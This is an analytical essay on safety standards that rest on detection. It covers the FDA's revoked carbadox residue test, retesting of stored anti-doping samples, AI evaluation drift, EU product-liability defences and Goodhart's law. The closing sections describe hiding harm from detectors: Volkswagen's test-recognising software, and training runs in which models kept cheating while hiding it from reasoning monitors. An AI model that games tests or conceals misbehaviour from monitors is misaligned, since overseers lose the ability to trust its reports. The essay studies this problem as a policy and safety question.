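Chemists often can't measure every dangerous residue of a drug directly, so they measure a *marker*, a substance whose concentration indicates how much of the dangerous residue is left. For carbadox the marker is a harmless breakdown product called QCA. When the FDA approved the QCA test in 1998, it believed that all the cancer-causing residues disappeared from the meat within 72 hours and that QCA took longer. On that assumption, the dangerous residues would be gone well before QCA fell to 30 parts per billion in the liver. Later that year the FDA cut the waiting period before slaughter from 70 days to 42.

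The assumption was wrong. The FDA's *Phibro Animal Health Corp.; Carbadox in Medicated Swine Feed* (2023) describes data that the maker gave to an international expert committee in 2003. The data showed that desoxycarbadox, a carcinogen that forms when the drug breaks down, was still present after 15 days, the latest point tested. Nobody knew how much of the dangerous residue remained at a given level of QCA, so QCA was no longer useful as a marker.

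The FDA told the company in 2005 that it needed data on this relationship. In 2011 it ordered the company to hand over everything relevant. It proposed to withdraw the drug in 2016, dropped that proposal in 2020, held a public hearing in 2022 and revoked the test in November 2023. During this process, it emerged that the FDA had never published the 1998 method, though its rules required it to. For 25 years, the drug's legality had depended on a test that was "approved by regulation" only in that the FDA and the company treated it as approved.

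One of the FDA's calculations shows how much depends on what regulators assume about things they can't identify. Seventy days after the last dose, pig liver contained 13.3 parts per billion of carbadox residues of all kinds. QCA made up 9.9 per cent of that, which leaves

13.3 × (1 − 0.099) ≈ 11.98

parts per billion. The level in liver that corresponds to a one-in-a-million risk is 0.915, so the remainder was about 13 times too high. But FDA rules treat every residue of a carcinogen as dangerous until the agency has judged it harmless, and most of this remainder was unidentified.

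In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024), Phibro argues that the remainder is harmless because residues bound to animal tissue can't hurt the people who eat it, and the short-lived products of carbadox break down long before slaughter. Similar arguments did not persuade the FDA in 2023. When Phibro said that six newly identified breakdown products were present "only fleetingly", the FDA replied that the study in question could not detect them below 20 parts per billion, more than 20 times the level that matters.

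An expert for Phibro estimated that desoxycarbadox falls to 0.915 parts per billion after about 23 days, well within the 42-day waiting period. Phibro proposed measuring it with a Canadian test that can detect 0.015 parts per billion. The same expert estimated that this test would detect it until about day 75. So even if desoxycarbadox were the only dangerous residue, the waiting period would have been long enough under the 1987 definition but would be too short under the current one if the FDA adopted the Canadian test.

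Phibro's complaint about the process deserves some sympathy. The law entitles the company to a formal hearing before the FDA withdraws a drug, but by revoking the test first, the FDA settled the main question without one. Phibro quotes officials telling each other that considering its evidence was a "big waste of time" and that "we aren't changing our mind". It also points out that the FDA told consumers on its own website that they didn't need to change what they ate.

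Phibro sued in January 2024, and the FDA asked the court to dismiss the case. In *Phibro Animal Health Corporation v. Califf et al*, Judge John D. Bates (2024) agreed that the suit was premature because the FDA had not yet ruled on the company's request for a hearing, as Koblitz, Snow and colleagues (2024) explain in *From the Porcine to the Ridiculous to the Court of Appeals*. Phibro may keep selling the drug until the FDA withdraws the approvals. The FDA had proposed withdrawing them in *Phibro Animal Health Corp.; Proposal to Withdraw Approval*, on the day it revoked the test. In a statement quoted in Pork Business' *Phibro Animal Health Defends Safety and Use of Mecadox*, the company said it "believes fully in the safety" of its product.

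Two years later carbadox was still on the market. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Immediately Withdraw Approval of Carbadox* (2025), a letter dated 4 November, 20 campaign groups urged the FDA to refuse the hearing and ban the drug, as the European Union, Canada, China and others had done. By then the United States had gone almost two years without an approved way to check pork for carbadox's cancer-causing residues.

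The test could not rule out a risk that the law treats as too high, though the evidence doesn't show that anyone has got cancer from eating this pork. That is enough to ban the drug under the DES proviso, because the exception applies only if an adequate test finds nothing. Under a permission reading, in which a product stays on sale until someone detects harm, losing the test would have protected the drug. The loss has had much the same effect in practice so far, since the approvals remain in force while the FDA decides.

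### Four choices of detector

Anyone who writes a standard that defines safety by detection has to decide what happens when detectors improve. They can keep the detector used at approval, use the best one available at any given time, assume an ideal one, or require one that can detect a stated level of risk.

Suppose an imaginary drug leaves 0.4 parts per billion in meat, and one part per billion corresponds to a one-in-a-million risk of cancer. The best test can detect residues down to 10 parts per billion in 1970, 0.8 in 1990 and 0.1 in 2010. If any residue that a test finds leads to a ban, the drug is banned in 2010 but not in 1970 or 1990, even though the drug and the meat stay the same.

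| Detector | 1970 | 1990 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen in 1970 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Best available | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Ideal | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Must reach one part per billion | Banned, as no test is good enough | Allowed | Allowed with the 1990 test, banned with the new one |

The frozen detector gives the manufacturer certainty, which is what the industry wanted from Flemming. But if the drug leaves 5 parts per billion instead of 0.4, its risk is five times the acceptable level, and the frozen test never detects the residue. If the law used the best available detector, people would eat the drug for up to 20 years before the ban. A regulator who required a test that could detect one part per billion would never have allowed the drug.

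In 2010, when chemists improve their instruments, a rule based on the best available detector would ban the original drug for its residue of 0.4 parts per billion, even though the drug is no more dangerous than before and its risk is within the accepted limit. Such a rule also discourages manufacturers from paying for better chemistry. A rule based on an ideal detector would ban almost everything, because a few molecules of most drugs probably remain somewhere. The Department of Justice accepted that the proviso would have had no practical effect if it had required proof that no residue at all was present.

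Requiring a detector that reaches a stated level of risk seems the best of these choices, and it is the only one on which a poor detector counts against the product. It works even better without the last step that the Department of Justice insisted on, because the regulator can then use its best test and still disregard findings below the limit. The drug would then be allowed in 2010 with either test. But adopting this rule means rejecting the threshold reading, because someone first decides how much risk is acceptable, for reasons unconnected with any instrument, and the detector then has to be good enough to find that level of risk.

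To apply the same rule to the chatbot with a million conversations a day, a regulator might decide that harm in one conversation in 10,000 is the most that people should accept. The existing audit reads 1,000 conversations and can't reliably detect anything rarer than one in 270. With the same classifier, which catches four in five harmful conversations, the auditors would need to read

3 / (0.8 × 0.0001) = 37,500

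conversations. Until they did, a clean audit would not count. The harder step is choosing the one in 10,000. The FDA can estimate the risk of cancer from experiments on animals, although Phibro objects that these use very high doses. Nobody has an equivalent for the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon.

### Testing stored records again

Better detection methods can also reveal past violations. Anti-doping laboratories store athletes' samples so that they can reanalyse them with newer methods, and under the World Anti-Doping Code officials can bring a case up to ten years after the offence. In July 2016 the International Olympic Committee announced that 98 athletes had tested positive after reanalysis of 1,243 stored samples from the 2008 and 2012 Games, or about one for every 13 samples. Many of the new findings came from tests for steroid breakdown products that stay in the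 body much longer than those the original tests looked for.

That figure shows that a clean result at the time could prove little. It doesn't mean that one athlete in 13 was doping, because the committee chose which samples to re-analyse. Storing samples may also deter athletes from doping, because they can't know what a laboratory will be able to find in ten years.

AI developers could re-test old records more easily than sports officials can re-test old samples. Chemists use up a little of a urine sample each time they test it, but a company can search its transcripts as often as it likes. Suppose the chatbot's auditors keep the 1,000 conversations they read each day, and after a year they build their first classifier for sycophancy. If one conversation in 10,000 involves harmful flattery, the 365,000 stored conversations will contain about 36 cases, and a classifier that catches four in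 five will find about 29. Without the stored conversations, the auditors would have known nothing about the problem in that year. Anthropic did a re-test of this kind when it searched 481 million transcripts after learning that an earlier scan had missed an incident.

Developers can also keep old models and test them with questions that nobody thought of when the models were in use, which no laboratory can do with an athlete's sample. OpenAI, for example, could run its present tests for sycophancy on models from before April 2025 to find out whether the problem began with that month's update.

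Stored records can't reveal everything. A transcript of Ana's conversation contains the chatbot's advice but not the job she would have had. Users may also want their conversations deleted, with good reason. And a company that holds its own transcripts has a conflict of interest, because keeping fewer of them reduces its chances of an embarrassing discovery. Anti-doping officials largely avoid this conflict by storing samples in laboratories instead of leaving them with the athletes' teams.

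A rule would also have to specify what changes when harm is discovered late. In the DES case, a finding from an unapproved test couldn't trigger the ban, but an athlete can lose a medal because of a test that didn't exist when she won it. If a new classifier reveals that an AI company's model gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice last year, the company could at least warn them, whether or not the release was proper at the time.

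### Detectors that fall behind

*Detector drift* is change over time in what detectors can find, either absolutely or relative to the systems they test. For chemical residues, the drift has all been toward better detection, because a molecule of DES is the same as it was in 1962 and chemists have become much better at finding it. AI systems keep changing, so an unchanged test can become less sensitive, and even an improved test may detect less in the latest model than the old test did in earlier ones.

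METR described this problem in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

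At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year. Test designers who wanted to stay ahead for a year would need tasks that take a person 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, and somebody, preferably several people, would have to do each task to find out how long it takes. When a model can complete almost every task in a set, the results no longer distinguish a capable model from a far more capable one. A developer that has promised extra safeguards above some level of ability could then fail to notice that a model has passed that level, because its tests can't measure ability that high.

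METR's figures concern ability, which is only part of what safety tests look for. The same thing can happen to a search for harm. Suppose auditors read 37,500 conversations a day, enough to detect harm in one conversation in 10,000, and a new version of the chatbot does harm in subtler ways. If their classifier now catches one harmful conversation in five instead of four in five, the detection limit becomes

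3 / (0.2 × 37,500) = 0.0004

or one conversation in 2,500. The auditors are doing the same work as before and would probably notice nothing, since a less sensitive classifier produces cleaner results.

Markers can fail in the same way. A model's written remarks about being tested are a marker for how often it recognises a test, but the relationship between the two can change from one model to the next. The FDA's experience with QCA suggests rechecking that relationship for each new model.

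The four choices work out differently when the systems being tested change. A frozen detector was too lenient for the imaginary drug, but for AI it becomes more lenient with every model. The best available detector can get worse too. In chemistry, this year's best test should find at least as much as last year's, but the best test for a new AI model may find a smaller share of its harms than last year's test found in the previous model. An AI regulator would therefore have more reason than the FDA to require a stated sensitivity. The regulator would also have to confirm that sensitivity for each model, for example by planting known cases of harm among the records and counting how many the detector catches.

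The regulator would also need a deadline for acting when a detector fails that check. Carbadox stayed on sale for at least two years after its test was revoked, and the drug did not change in that time. But the time horizon of AI models would grow about a hundredfold in two years if METR's doubling rate held.

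## What could have been discovered: liability law

Courts deal with undetected harm later than regulators do, once someone has suffered it and wants compensation. Two legal rules depend on what people could have discovered. The *development risk defence* excuses a producer from paying for harm from a defect that no one could have discovered at the relevant time. The *discovery rule* starts a victim's time to sue only when she knows, or should know, that she has a claim. The defence can look like a precedent for treating undetectable harm as acceptable.

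### A defence that followed thalidomide

Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* traces the defence to thalidomide, a sedative that a German company sold without prescription from 1957. Pregnant women took it for nausea, and it caused malformations in about 4,000 babies in Germany. In December 1961 the doctor W. G. McBride warned in *The Lancet* that he had seen severe malformations in about a fifth of the babies whose mothers had taken it.

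Legislators disagreed about who should bear such losses. Germany's Medicines Act of 1976 made drug companies liable even for risks that nobody could have known about, and a draft European directive of the same year would have done the same for products in general. In 1979 the European Parliament proposed to exempt any producer who could prove that the defect had been undetectable. The final directive, in 1985, included this defence but let each member state exclude it.

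According to Izquierdo Grau, thalidomide's maker sold the drug without any animal or human trials. To decide whether the company could use the defence, a court would have asked whether tests that scientists knew how to run in 1957 could have revealed the danger, not whether the company had run them.

### Whose knowledge counts

The leading judgment on this point is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). Britain's version of the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission objected that this turned *strict liability*, under which a producer pays even if it did nothing wrong, into liability for negligence. A company could escape liability by showing it had taken its industry's usual precautions.

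The court dismissed the case, partly because no British court had yet interpreted the law in that way. But it also explained that, under the directive, the relevant knowledge includes the most advanced in any field, whatever the industry's usual practice. A producer can't plead ignorance, because the court presumes that it had this knowledge. The only exception is knowledge that wasn't accessible at the time. The court's adviser, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, gave the example of an academic in Manchuria who publishes a discovery in Chinese in a local journal. A European manufacturer could hardly be expected to know about it. Izquierdo Grau points out that machine translation has made this excuse less convincing.

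An AI developer would therefore have to prove that no accessible method could have revealed the defect, and a clean result from its own launch tests would not be enough. If a chatbot's auditors read only 1,000 conversations a day and miss a rare harm that reading 37,500 would have revealed, the harm was undetectable only at the level of auditing the company chose to fund. Neither the directive nor the judgment contains an exception for the cost of searching for defects.

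### The new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product and, in Article 11(1)(e), keeps the defence for a company that proves that the objective state of knowledge was "not such that the defectiveness could be discovered".

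Under the 1985 directive, knowledge counted only if it existed when the producer put the product into circulation. The new directive extends this to the period "in which the product was within the manufacturer's control", and control includes the ability to supply software updates. A company keeps control of a chatbot for as long as it runs the chatbot on its own servers.

Suppose such a company launches a chatbot in January 2027. In 2028 researchers invent a test that shows the chatbot's advice makes eating disorders worse, and in 2029 the chatbot harms a user in this way. If only the launch date counted, the company could still use the defence, even though it might have known about the danger for a year. It can't use the defence if its knowledge counts for as long as it controls the chatbot.

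The word "or" joins the two periods in the wording, so a company might argue that it need only prove ignorance at launch. But the explanatory text of the 2022 draft, which Izquierdo Grau quotes, refers only to knowledge while the product was under the manufacturer's control. This suggests the whole period counts. It is also unclear whether the discovery in 2028 removes the defence against a user whom the chatbot harmed in 2027, when nobody could have known.

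A separate defence lets companies escape liability if the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11(2) removes that defence for software, including updates, within the manufacturer's control. It does not remove the development risk defence, so AI developers can still try to use it.

OpenAI would probably have failed this test if the new directive had applied to the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Its staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy, and they could have tested for it before launch. But a user would still have needed to show death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to property or personal data files, because the directive covers only these. Ana, whose chatbot steered her into a worse job, lost salary and perhaps some happiness, so she could not claim under the directive even if she could prove every part of her case.

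### Known risks, unknown items

Courts have disagreed about whether the defence applies when a producer knows that a few of its products are dangerous but can't tell which ones.

Germany's highest civil court decided such a case in 1995, after a reusable bottle of mineral water exploded and injured a nine-year-old girl. The bottle had a very fine crack. The court held that the defence did not apply even if no inspection could have found the crack, because bottlers knew that reused bottles sometimes burst. The defence was for dangers that nobody could recognise and didn't cover the occasional faulty item in a production line.

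In 1999 a district court in Amsterdam took a different view. A patient had caught HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery, because the donor had given blood too soon after infection for the tests then in use to detect the virus. The court agreed that the blood was defective, since the public could expect blood to be free of HIV. But it accepted the defence, even though specialists knew that infected blood could occasionally pass the tests.

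The fullest discussion is in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another*, a 2001 English judgment from the Queen's Bench Division. The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood and blood products since March 1988, according to the text reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*. Doctors had known for years that some donated blood carried the infection, but at first they had no way to screen for it. The blood authorities argued that people could not expect a level of safety that nobody could provide.

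Mr Justice Burton disagreed. He held that the blood was defective and that it was irrelevant whether anyone could have avoided the risk, according to *The Hepatitis C case*, a summary by the law firm CMS. He also rejected the development risk defence because the risk was known, even though nobody could find the virus in a particular bag. The government decided not to appeal, telling Parliament that it didn't want to put the claimants through more uncertainty (Hansard, 2001).

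The Dutch court had a point about blame, since the blood service could not have protected that patient without stopping transfusions. But strict liability doesn't depend on blame, and a producer who knows the rate of a defect can warn people, buy insurance or include the cost in its price without knowing which items are faulty. The English and German view therefore fits the purpose of the defence better.

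It also leaves AI developers with much less protection. Developers know that chatbots sometimes invent facts, including doses of medicines. If a chatbot had a million conversations a day and gave a dangerous dose in one of every 100,000, it would do so about ten times a day. The developer could predict that number, but not which conversations would contain the errors. Under the reasoning in these cases, the developer could not use the defence in England or Germany. A Dutch court might be more willing to allow it, unless the developer could have caught the error by checking each dose against a database.

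### Asbestos and antibiotics in New Jersey

New Jersey's Supreme Court gave two very different answers to similar questions within two years. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), workers with diseases caused by asbestos sued manufacturers that had not warned them. The manufacturers argued that nobody had known of the danger at the time. The court did not allow this defence, because the products had been unsafe whether or not anyone knew.

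The court also gave practical reasons. Manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries among their customers, and trials about what scientists could have known decades earlier would be long and confusing. The court added that what scientists know about a product depends partly on how much the industry spends on safety research, so companies that have to pay for injuries from unknown dangers have a reason to look for those dangers.

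*Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984) concerned an antibiotic that had turned a young girl's teeth grey. This time the court held that a drug company had to warn only about dangers it knew or should have known about, but that the company had to prove the information had not been reasonably available. The court confined *Beshada* to the circumstances of that case.

*Feldman* gives producers fairer notice of what they have to do. *Beshada* gives them a better incentive to do research, which matters a great deal for AI because developers have the closest access to their own models and do much of the research on them. The objective test prevents a single company from benefiting by ignoring methods that already exist, but a whole industry can still benefit when nobody invents a better one.

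Neither judgment implies that asbestos or the antibiotic was harmless until scientists discovered the danger. The judges disagreed about when a manufacturer should pay.

### Time to sue

The leading American case on the discovery rule is *Urie v. Thompson* (1949). Tom Urie had worked on steam locomotives for about 30 years, breathing dust from the sand that trains drop on the rails for grip. In 1940 he became too ill to work, and doctors diagnosed silicosis, a lung disease. He sued in 1941. The railway argued that he was too late, because the law allowed three years for a claim and he must have had the disease for longer than that. The Supreme Court refused to let him lose his rights through "blameless ignorance", and held that he counted as injured only when the effects of the dust appeared.

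The court was deciding when a time limit started, so it did not need to deny that the dust had been damaging Urie's lungs for years. Taken literally, though, its wording resembles the constitutive reading, on which there is no harm until someone can find it.

The House of Lords was stricter about this in *Cartledge v. E. Jopling & Sons* (1963). Workers at an English steel foundry had also developed a lung disease from dust. The Lords held that the workers had been injured before anyone could have discovered it, so their time to sue had run out before they knew they were ill. The judges thought this result unjust, and Parliament changed the law that year to give such victims more time to sue, while still treating the injury as having begun before it could be discovered.

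The new European directive uses the same approach. Under Article 16, a victim has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should reasonably have known about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The damage therefore exists before she becomes aware of it. Article 17 sets a final limit of ten years from the date the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. If a company substantially modifies a product, this period restarts for the modified version.

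Under a ten-year limit, the DES daughters who developed cancer in their teens or early twenties would have lost their claims before they fell ill. The longer limit of 25 years would have allowed most of them to sue, but a woman diagnosed at 30 would still have been too late.

Britain still has a ten-year limit on product liability claims. A contributor to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, argues that the limit often ends claims before the victims could reasonably have known about them. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed extending the limit to 25 years for latent harm, according to its *Product liability* page.

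Extra time does not help people who can never learn that they are victims. If an AI system causes 10,000 of the ten million cases of an illness among its users each year, the chance that it caused any given patient's illness is about one in 1,000. The directive lets courts presume a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, but the claimant still has to show that the link is likely. None of these patients could show that from the totals alone.

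### Blameless and safe

A developer might draw the following conclusion from the development risk defence:

1. A producer does not have to pay for harm from a defect that nobody could have discovered.
2. If a producer does not have to pay for the harm a product causes, the product is safe enough in law.
3. So a product is safe enough in law if nobody can discover its defects.

The mistake is in step 2. Article 11 exempts companies from liability for damage "caused by a defective product", and Article 7 defines a defective product as one that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A company needs the exemption only if its product is unsafe in this sense. Izquierdo Grau likewise describes defectiveness as a precondition for the exemption. A company that qualifies for it is blameless, or at least does not have to pay, but its product was still unsafe.

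Whether a product is defective depends partly on time. Under the directive, a better product doesn't make an earlier one defective, so a car from 1980 isn't defective merely because later cars have airbags. This rule limits the safety that people can expect from a product, but it doesn't make that safety depend on whether anyone can find the harm.

The defence doesn't give a company permission to keep selling the product either. If researchers discover the defect, a regulator can order a recall, even if the company never has to pay the first victims. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also listed "pre-release safety evidence" and "liability and redress" as separate gaps in the regulation of AI.

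### Who should pay for the unknowable

The best argument for the defence is that it is unfair to make a company pay for something it could not have prevented. A company that has read every relevant study and run every known test has done all that anyone could ask. The 1985 directive refers to a "fair apportionment of risk" between producers and injured people.

But the victim is blameless too, and one of them has to bear the loss. Strict liability already makes blameless producers pay, as it did with the mineral-water company. A producer can also usually spread the cost among its users. If an AI system seriously injures 10,000 of its 100 million users and each victim should receive €50,000, the total is €500 million, or €5 per user, whereas each victim loses €50,000 without compensation.

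The argument from innovation is that companies may abandon useful products if they could face unlimited claims for dangers that nobody can foresee. Insurers can't easily price such a risk. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) calls for a balance between innovation and consumer protection, and for a system that lets insurers price the risks of new technologies. Unlimited claims could also hurt later victims, because a company that goes bankrupt after the first wave of claims can't compensate them.

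This argument is strongest for products such as vaccines, where a delay may lead to deaths. It is weaker for known types of defect, which the defence generally doesn't cover. When members of the European Parliament argued about AI liability in October 2026, a Green member answered the appeal to innovation by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). That is a fair reply to a company seeking protection from liability for ordinary defects, but it doesn't address dangers that nobody could have known about.

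When victims can't recover money because no one is liable under the directive, Article 8 allows states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without using public funds. An industry fund could pay people harmed by unknowable defects without exposing any single company to an unlimited bill. Companies would have to pay into the fund, but they could plan for regular contributions much more easily than for a sudden claim.

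### The case against the defence for AI

Izquierdo Grau thinks that lawmakers should remove the defence for AI, or that courts should interpret it very narrowly, because companies could otherwise blame the unpredictability of their systems and leave injured people without compensation. But it is well known that AI systems can behave unpredictably, so a company that sells one has accepted that risk.

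This argument would rule out the defence for every drug if "it may do something unexpected" were enough to make a risk known, since doctors in 1957 knew that a new drug might have unexpected side effects. In the English blood case, doctors knew of a much more specific risk, that transfusions could transmit this kind of hepatitis. The argument works well for invented drug doses, which developers already know about, but less well for an effect nobody has thought of, such as a change in how children learn to speak after years of talking to chatbots.

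Izquierdo Grau also argues that AI is more predictable than it seems. A self-driving car bases its decisions on data from its own journeys and those of other cars in the fleet, so its manufacturer can foresee much of what it will do. This may be true on ordinary roads, but a fleet that has rarely driven in snow provides little evidence about driving in snow, and a manufacturer would most want an excuse in such unfamiliar conditions.

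The argument from control is stronger. A company that sold a drug in 1960 could do little about the pills people had already bought, but an AI company can often update its product or switch it off. Izquierdo Grau concludes that a manufacturer should find it extremely difficult to use the defence while it has this power. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring for risks after release. A company that must monitor its product and can correct it has a poor excuse for harm that continues after someone could have noticed it, though it has a better excuse for the first injuries, which may occur before even a careful company could detect a problem.

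The 2022 draft that Izquierdo Grau criticised would have stopped states from excluding the defence. Article 18 of the final directive lets them keep existing exclusions. They can also introduce new ones for specific types of product, if these serve the public interest and go no further than necessary. A state could therefore try to exclude the defence for AI, but it would first have to notify the European Commission and might have to wait six months.

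Few states have used this freedom, and none of the exceptions that Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) listed in September concerns AI. Finland excludes the defence altogether, as it did under the old rules. Hungary limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed, and Germany's draft law excludes it for products of genetic engineering. Most other drafts keep it, including those of the Czech Republic, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). The *PLD implementation tracker* reports that the Dutch government saw no sign that excluding the defence would be desirable. By September, several countries had not published a draft.

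Finland's long experience suggests that a country can manage without the defence, though international companies may not change their plans for a market of under six million people. A separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive has been withdrawn. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. In Britain, the Law Commission proposes to count AI systems as products and keep the existing defences, adapted for digital products. It is taking comments until 14 January 2027.

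## When the detector becomes the target

A residue of DES in a cow's liver stays the same whichever test the inspectors use. Companies and AI systems can respond to a test, which leads to an objection that applies to every reading of the standard:

1. A detection-relative standard rewards developers for having little detected harm.
2. Detected harm falls when a developer removes harm, and also when it hides harm.
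3. Hiding harm is sometimes cheaper than removing it.
4. Developers tend to earn a reward in the cheapest way they can.
5. So a detection-relative standard will sometimes lead developers to hide harm instead of removing it.

Step 4 has exceptions, since many engineers would refuse to hide a danger to save money. Step 3 depends on how good the detector is and what happens to a developer that gets caught.

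### The price of hiding harm

Suppose an AI system causes 100 units of harm, and a regulator allows at most 10 units of detected harm. The developer can remove a unit for $3 or hide it for $1. Removing 90 units would cost $270 and leave 10 units of harm. Hiding 90 would cost $90 and leave all 100. Both plans meet the limit, so the cheapest way to comply is to hide 90 units and remove none. A stricter limit wouldn't help users. If the regulator allowed no detected harm, the developer would pay another $10 to hide the rest.

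Now suppose the regulator finds hidden harm with probability q and fines the developer 5 for each unit. Hiding a unit then costs 1 + 5q on average, and removing it is cheaper when

1 + 5q > 3

q > 0.4

The fine has to exceed 20 a unit if the regulator finds only a tenth of hidden harm, and 200 a unit if it finds only a hundredth. A fine that large might bankrupt a small company.

In practice, some harm is cheap to remove. If the first 60 units of harm cost only half a unit of money each to remove, the developer would remove those and hide 30. The standard would cut real harm from 100 units to 40, but the regulator would see only 10, so the system would look four times as safe as it was.

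### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. During the test, the exhaust controls worked fully and the cars met the legal limit. On the road, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Researchers at West Virginia University, who weren't looking for fraud, exposed the gap by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. After they published their results in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before admitting the deception in September 2015. Researchers at MIT and Harvard estimated that the extra pollution from the American cars would cause about 60 early deaths, but nobody could identify which deaths those would be.

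The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, or roughly €2,700 for each car. Cleaner hardware would probably have cost much less, so the plan made financial sense only if its planners thought discovery was unlikely. On the constitutive reading, though, the cars were clean relative to the laboratory test.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as *Goodhart's law*, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

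*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of four reasons measures fail. In *regressional* cases, the measure and the goal are only loosely related. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, which would produce a tall team but not the best one. In *extremal* cases, the relationship breaks down at extreme values. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk, which would have made it hard for him to play basketball.

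In *causal* cases, the measure and the goal go together because of something else. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that informative answers are often long, so a developer who rewards a chatbot for length might get longer answers that are no better. In *adversarial* cases, someone manipulates the measure on purpose. According to the paper, the models it studied were too weak to do this, but later ones might be able to. By 2026, GPT-6 Astra could do so, at least when OpenAI's testers pushed it to.

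Goodhart's law is a tendency with exceptions, and mathematicians have tried to work out when it holds. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as

M = G + ξ

where G is the goal and ξ is the error. For a safety test, G could be how safe a system really is and ξ how much safer it looks. Suppose both follow bell curves, independently of each other, with variances a and b. If a developer accepts only systems that score above some very high bar m, their average real safety is about

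a / (a + b) × m

With a = 4 and b = 1, about 80 per cent of a very high score is real. The test gradually loses its ability to rank the systems above the bar, but raising the bar still selects safer ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign*.

The result changes when enormous errors are fairly common. In their second example, the largest errors also tend to occur where G is lowest. As the bar rises, nearly every system that passes does so because of a huge error, and average real safety falls towards zero. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar reversal when extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme values of the goal. Among the top scorers, systems with higher scores then tend to be worse.

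Concealment is much more dangerous than ordinary measurement error. A noisy test might make a system look somewhat safer than it is, but a system that hides severe harm well can get a perfect score. Nobody knows how common such errors are in tests of AI, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies to find out.

### Hiding harm without meaning to

Volkswagen's engineers concealed harm deliberately, and a model might do the same if it can recognise a test and has a reason to pass it. But harm can also become harder to detect without anyone intending it, for instance through training.

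In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and training makes the ones that earn reward more likely. Suppose a coding model sometimes takes shortcuts, and a monitor penalises the ones it detects. Training will make those shortcuts rarer, but any that the monitor misses still earn full reward and may become more common. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, and its developer may sincerely believe that the shortcuts are disappearing.

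Choosing among finished systems can have a similar effect. Take the chatbot with a million conversations a day, one in a hundred of them harmful. The audit covers 1,000 conversations and flags about eight. Suppose the developer builds 20 versions, all equally harmful, and releases the one with the fewest flags. At least one version will more likely than not get three or fewer by luck. The developer would then seem to have cut harm by more than half, but the chatbot would still have 10,000 harmful conversations a day.

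A second audit of the winning version, with fresh conversations, would probably expose that kind of luck. But it wouldn't help if some versions' harm was harder to detect. If half the versions did harm through flattery, and the classifier caught only one flattering conversation in five, the audit would flag about two conversations for each of those versions instead of eight. One of the flattering versions would almost certainly win, and would probably do well in the second audit too.

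### When a penalty reached a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for misbehaviour. If training penalises what the text reveals, the model may stop revealing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally reached a model's written reasoning.

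Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an analysis of a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with cheating became 26 per cent more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

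If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. It left about 11 of the 100 unmentioned, compared with 46 of the 126. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the model was taking more shortcuts and leaving about four times as many unmentioned.

In a similar Google run where the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning, the model's remarks about cheating stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, though one small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Even at the end, the model openly discussed nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning was still worthwhile.

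OpenAI had found the same problem in 2025, in an experiment that deliberately applied the pressure. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes the study, in which Bowen Baker and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks while a monitor read its reasoning for signs of cheating, such as getting a program to pass its tests without writing the required code. They found that a little of this pressure improved the model's behaviour, but with too much, the model learned to keep cheating without making it obvious in its reasoning.

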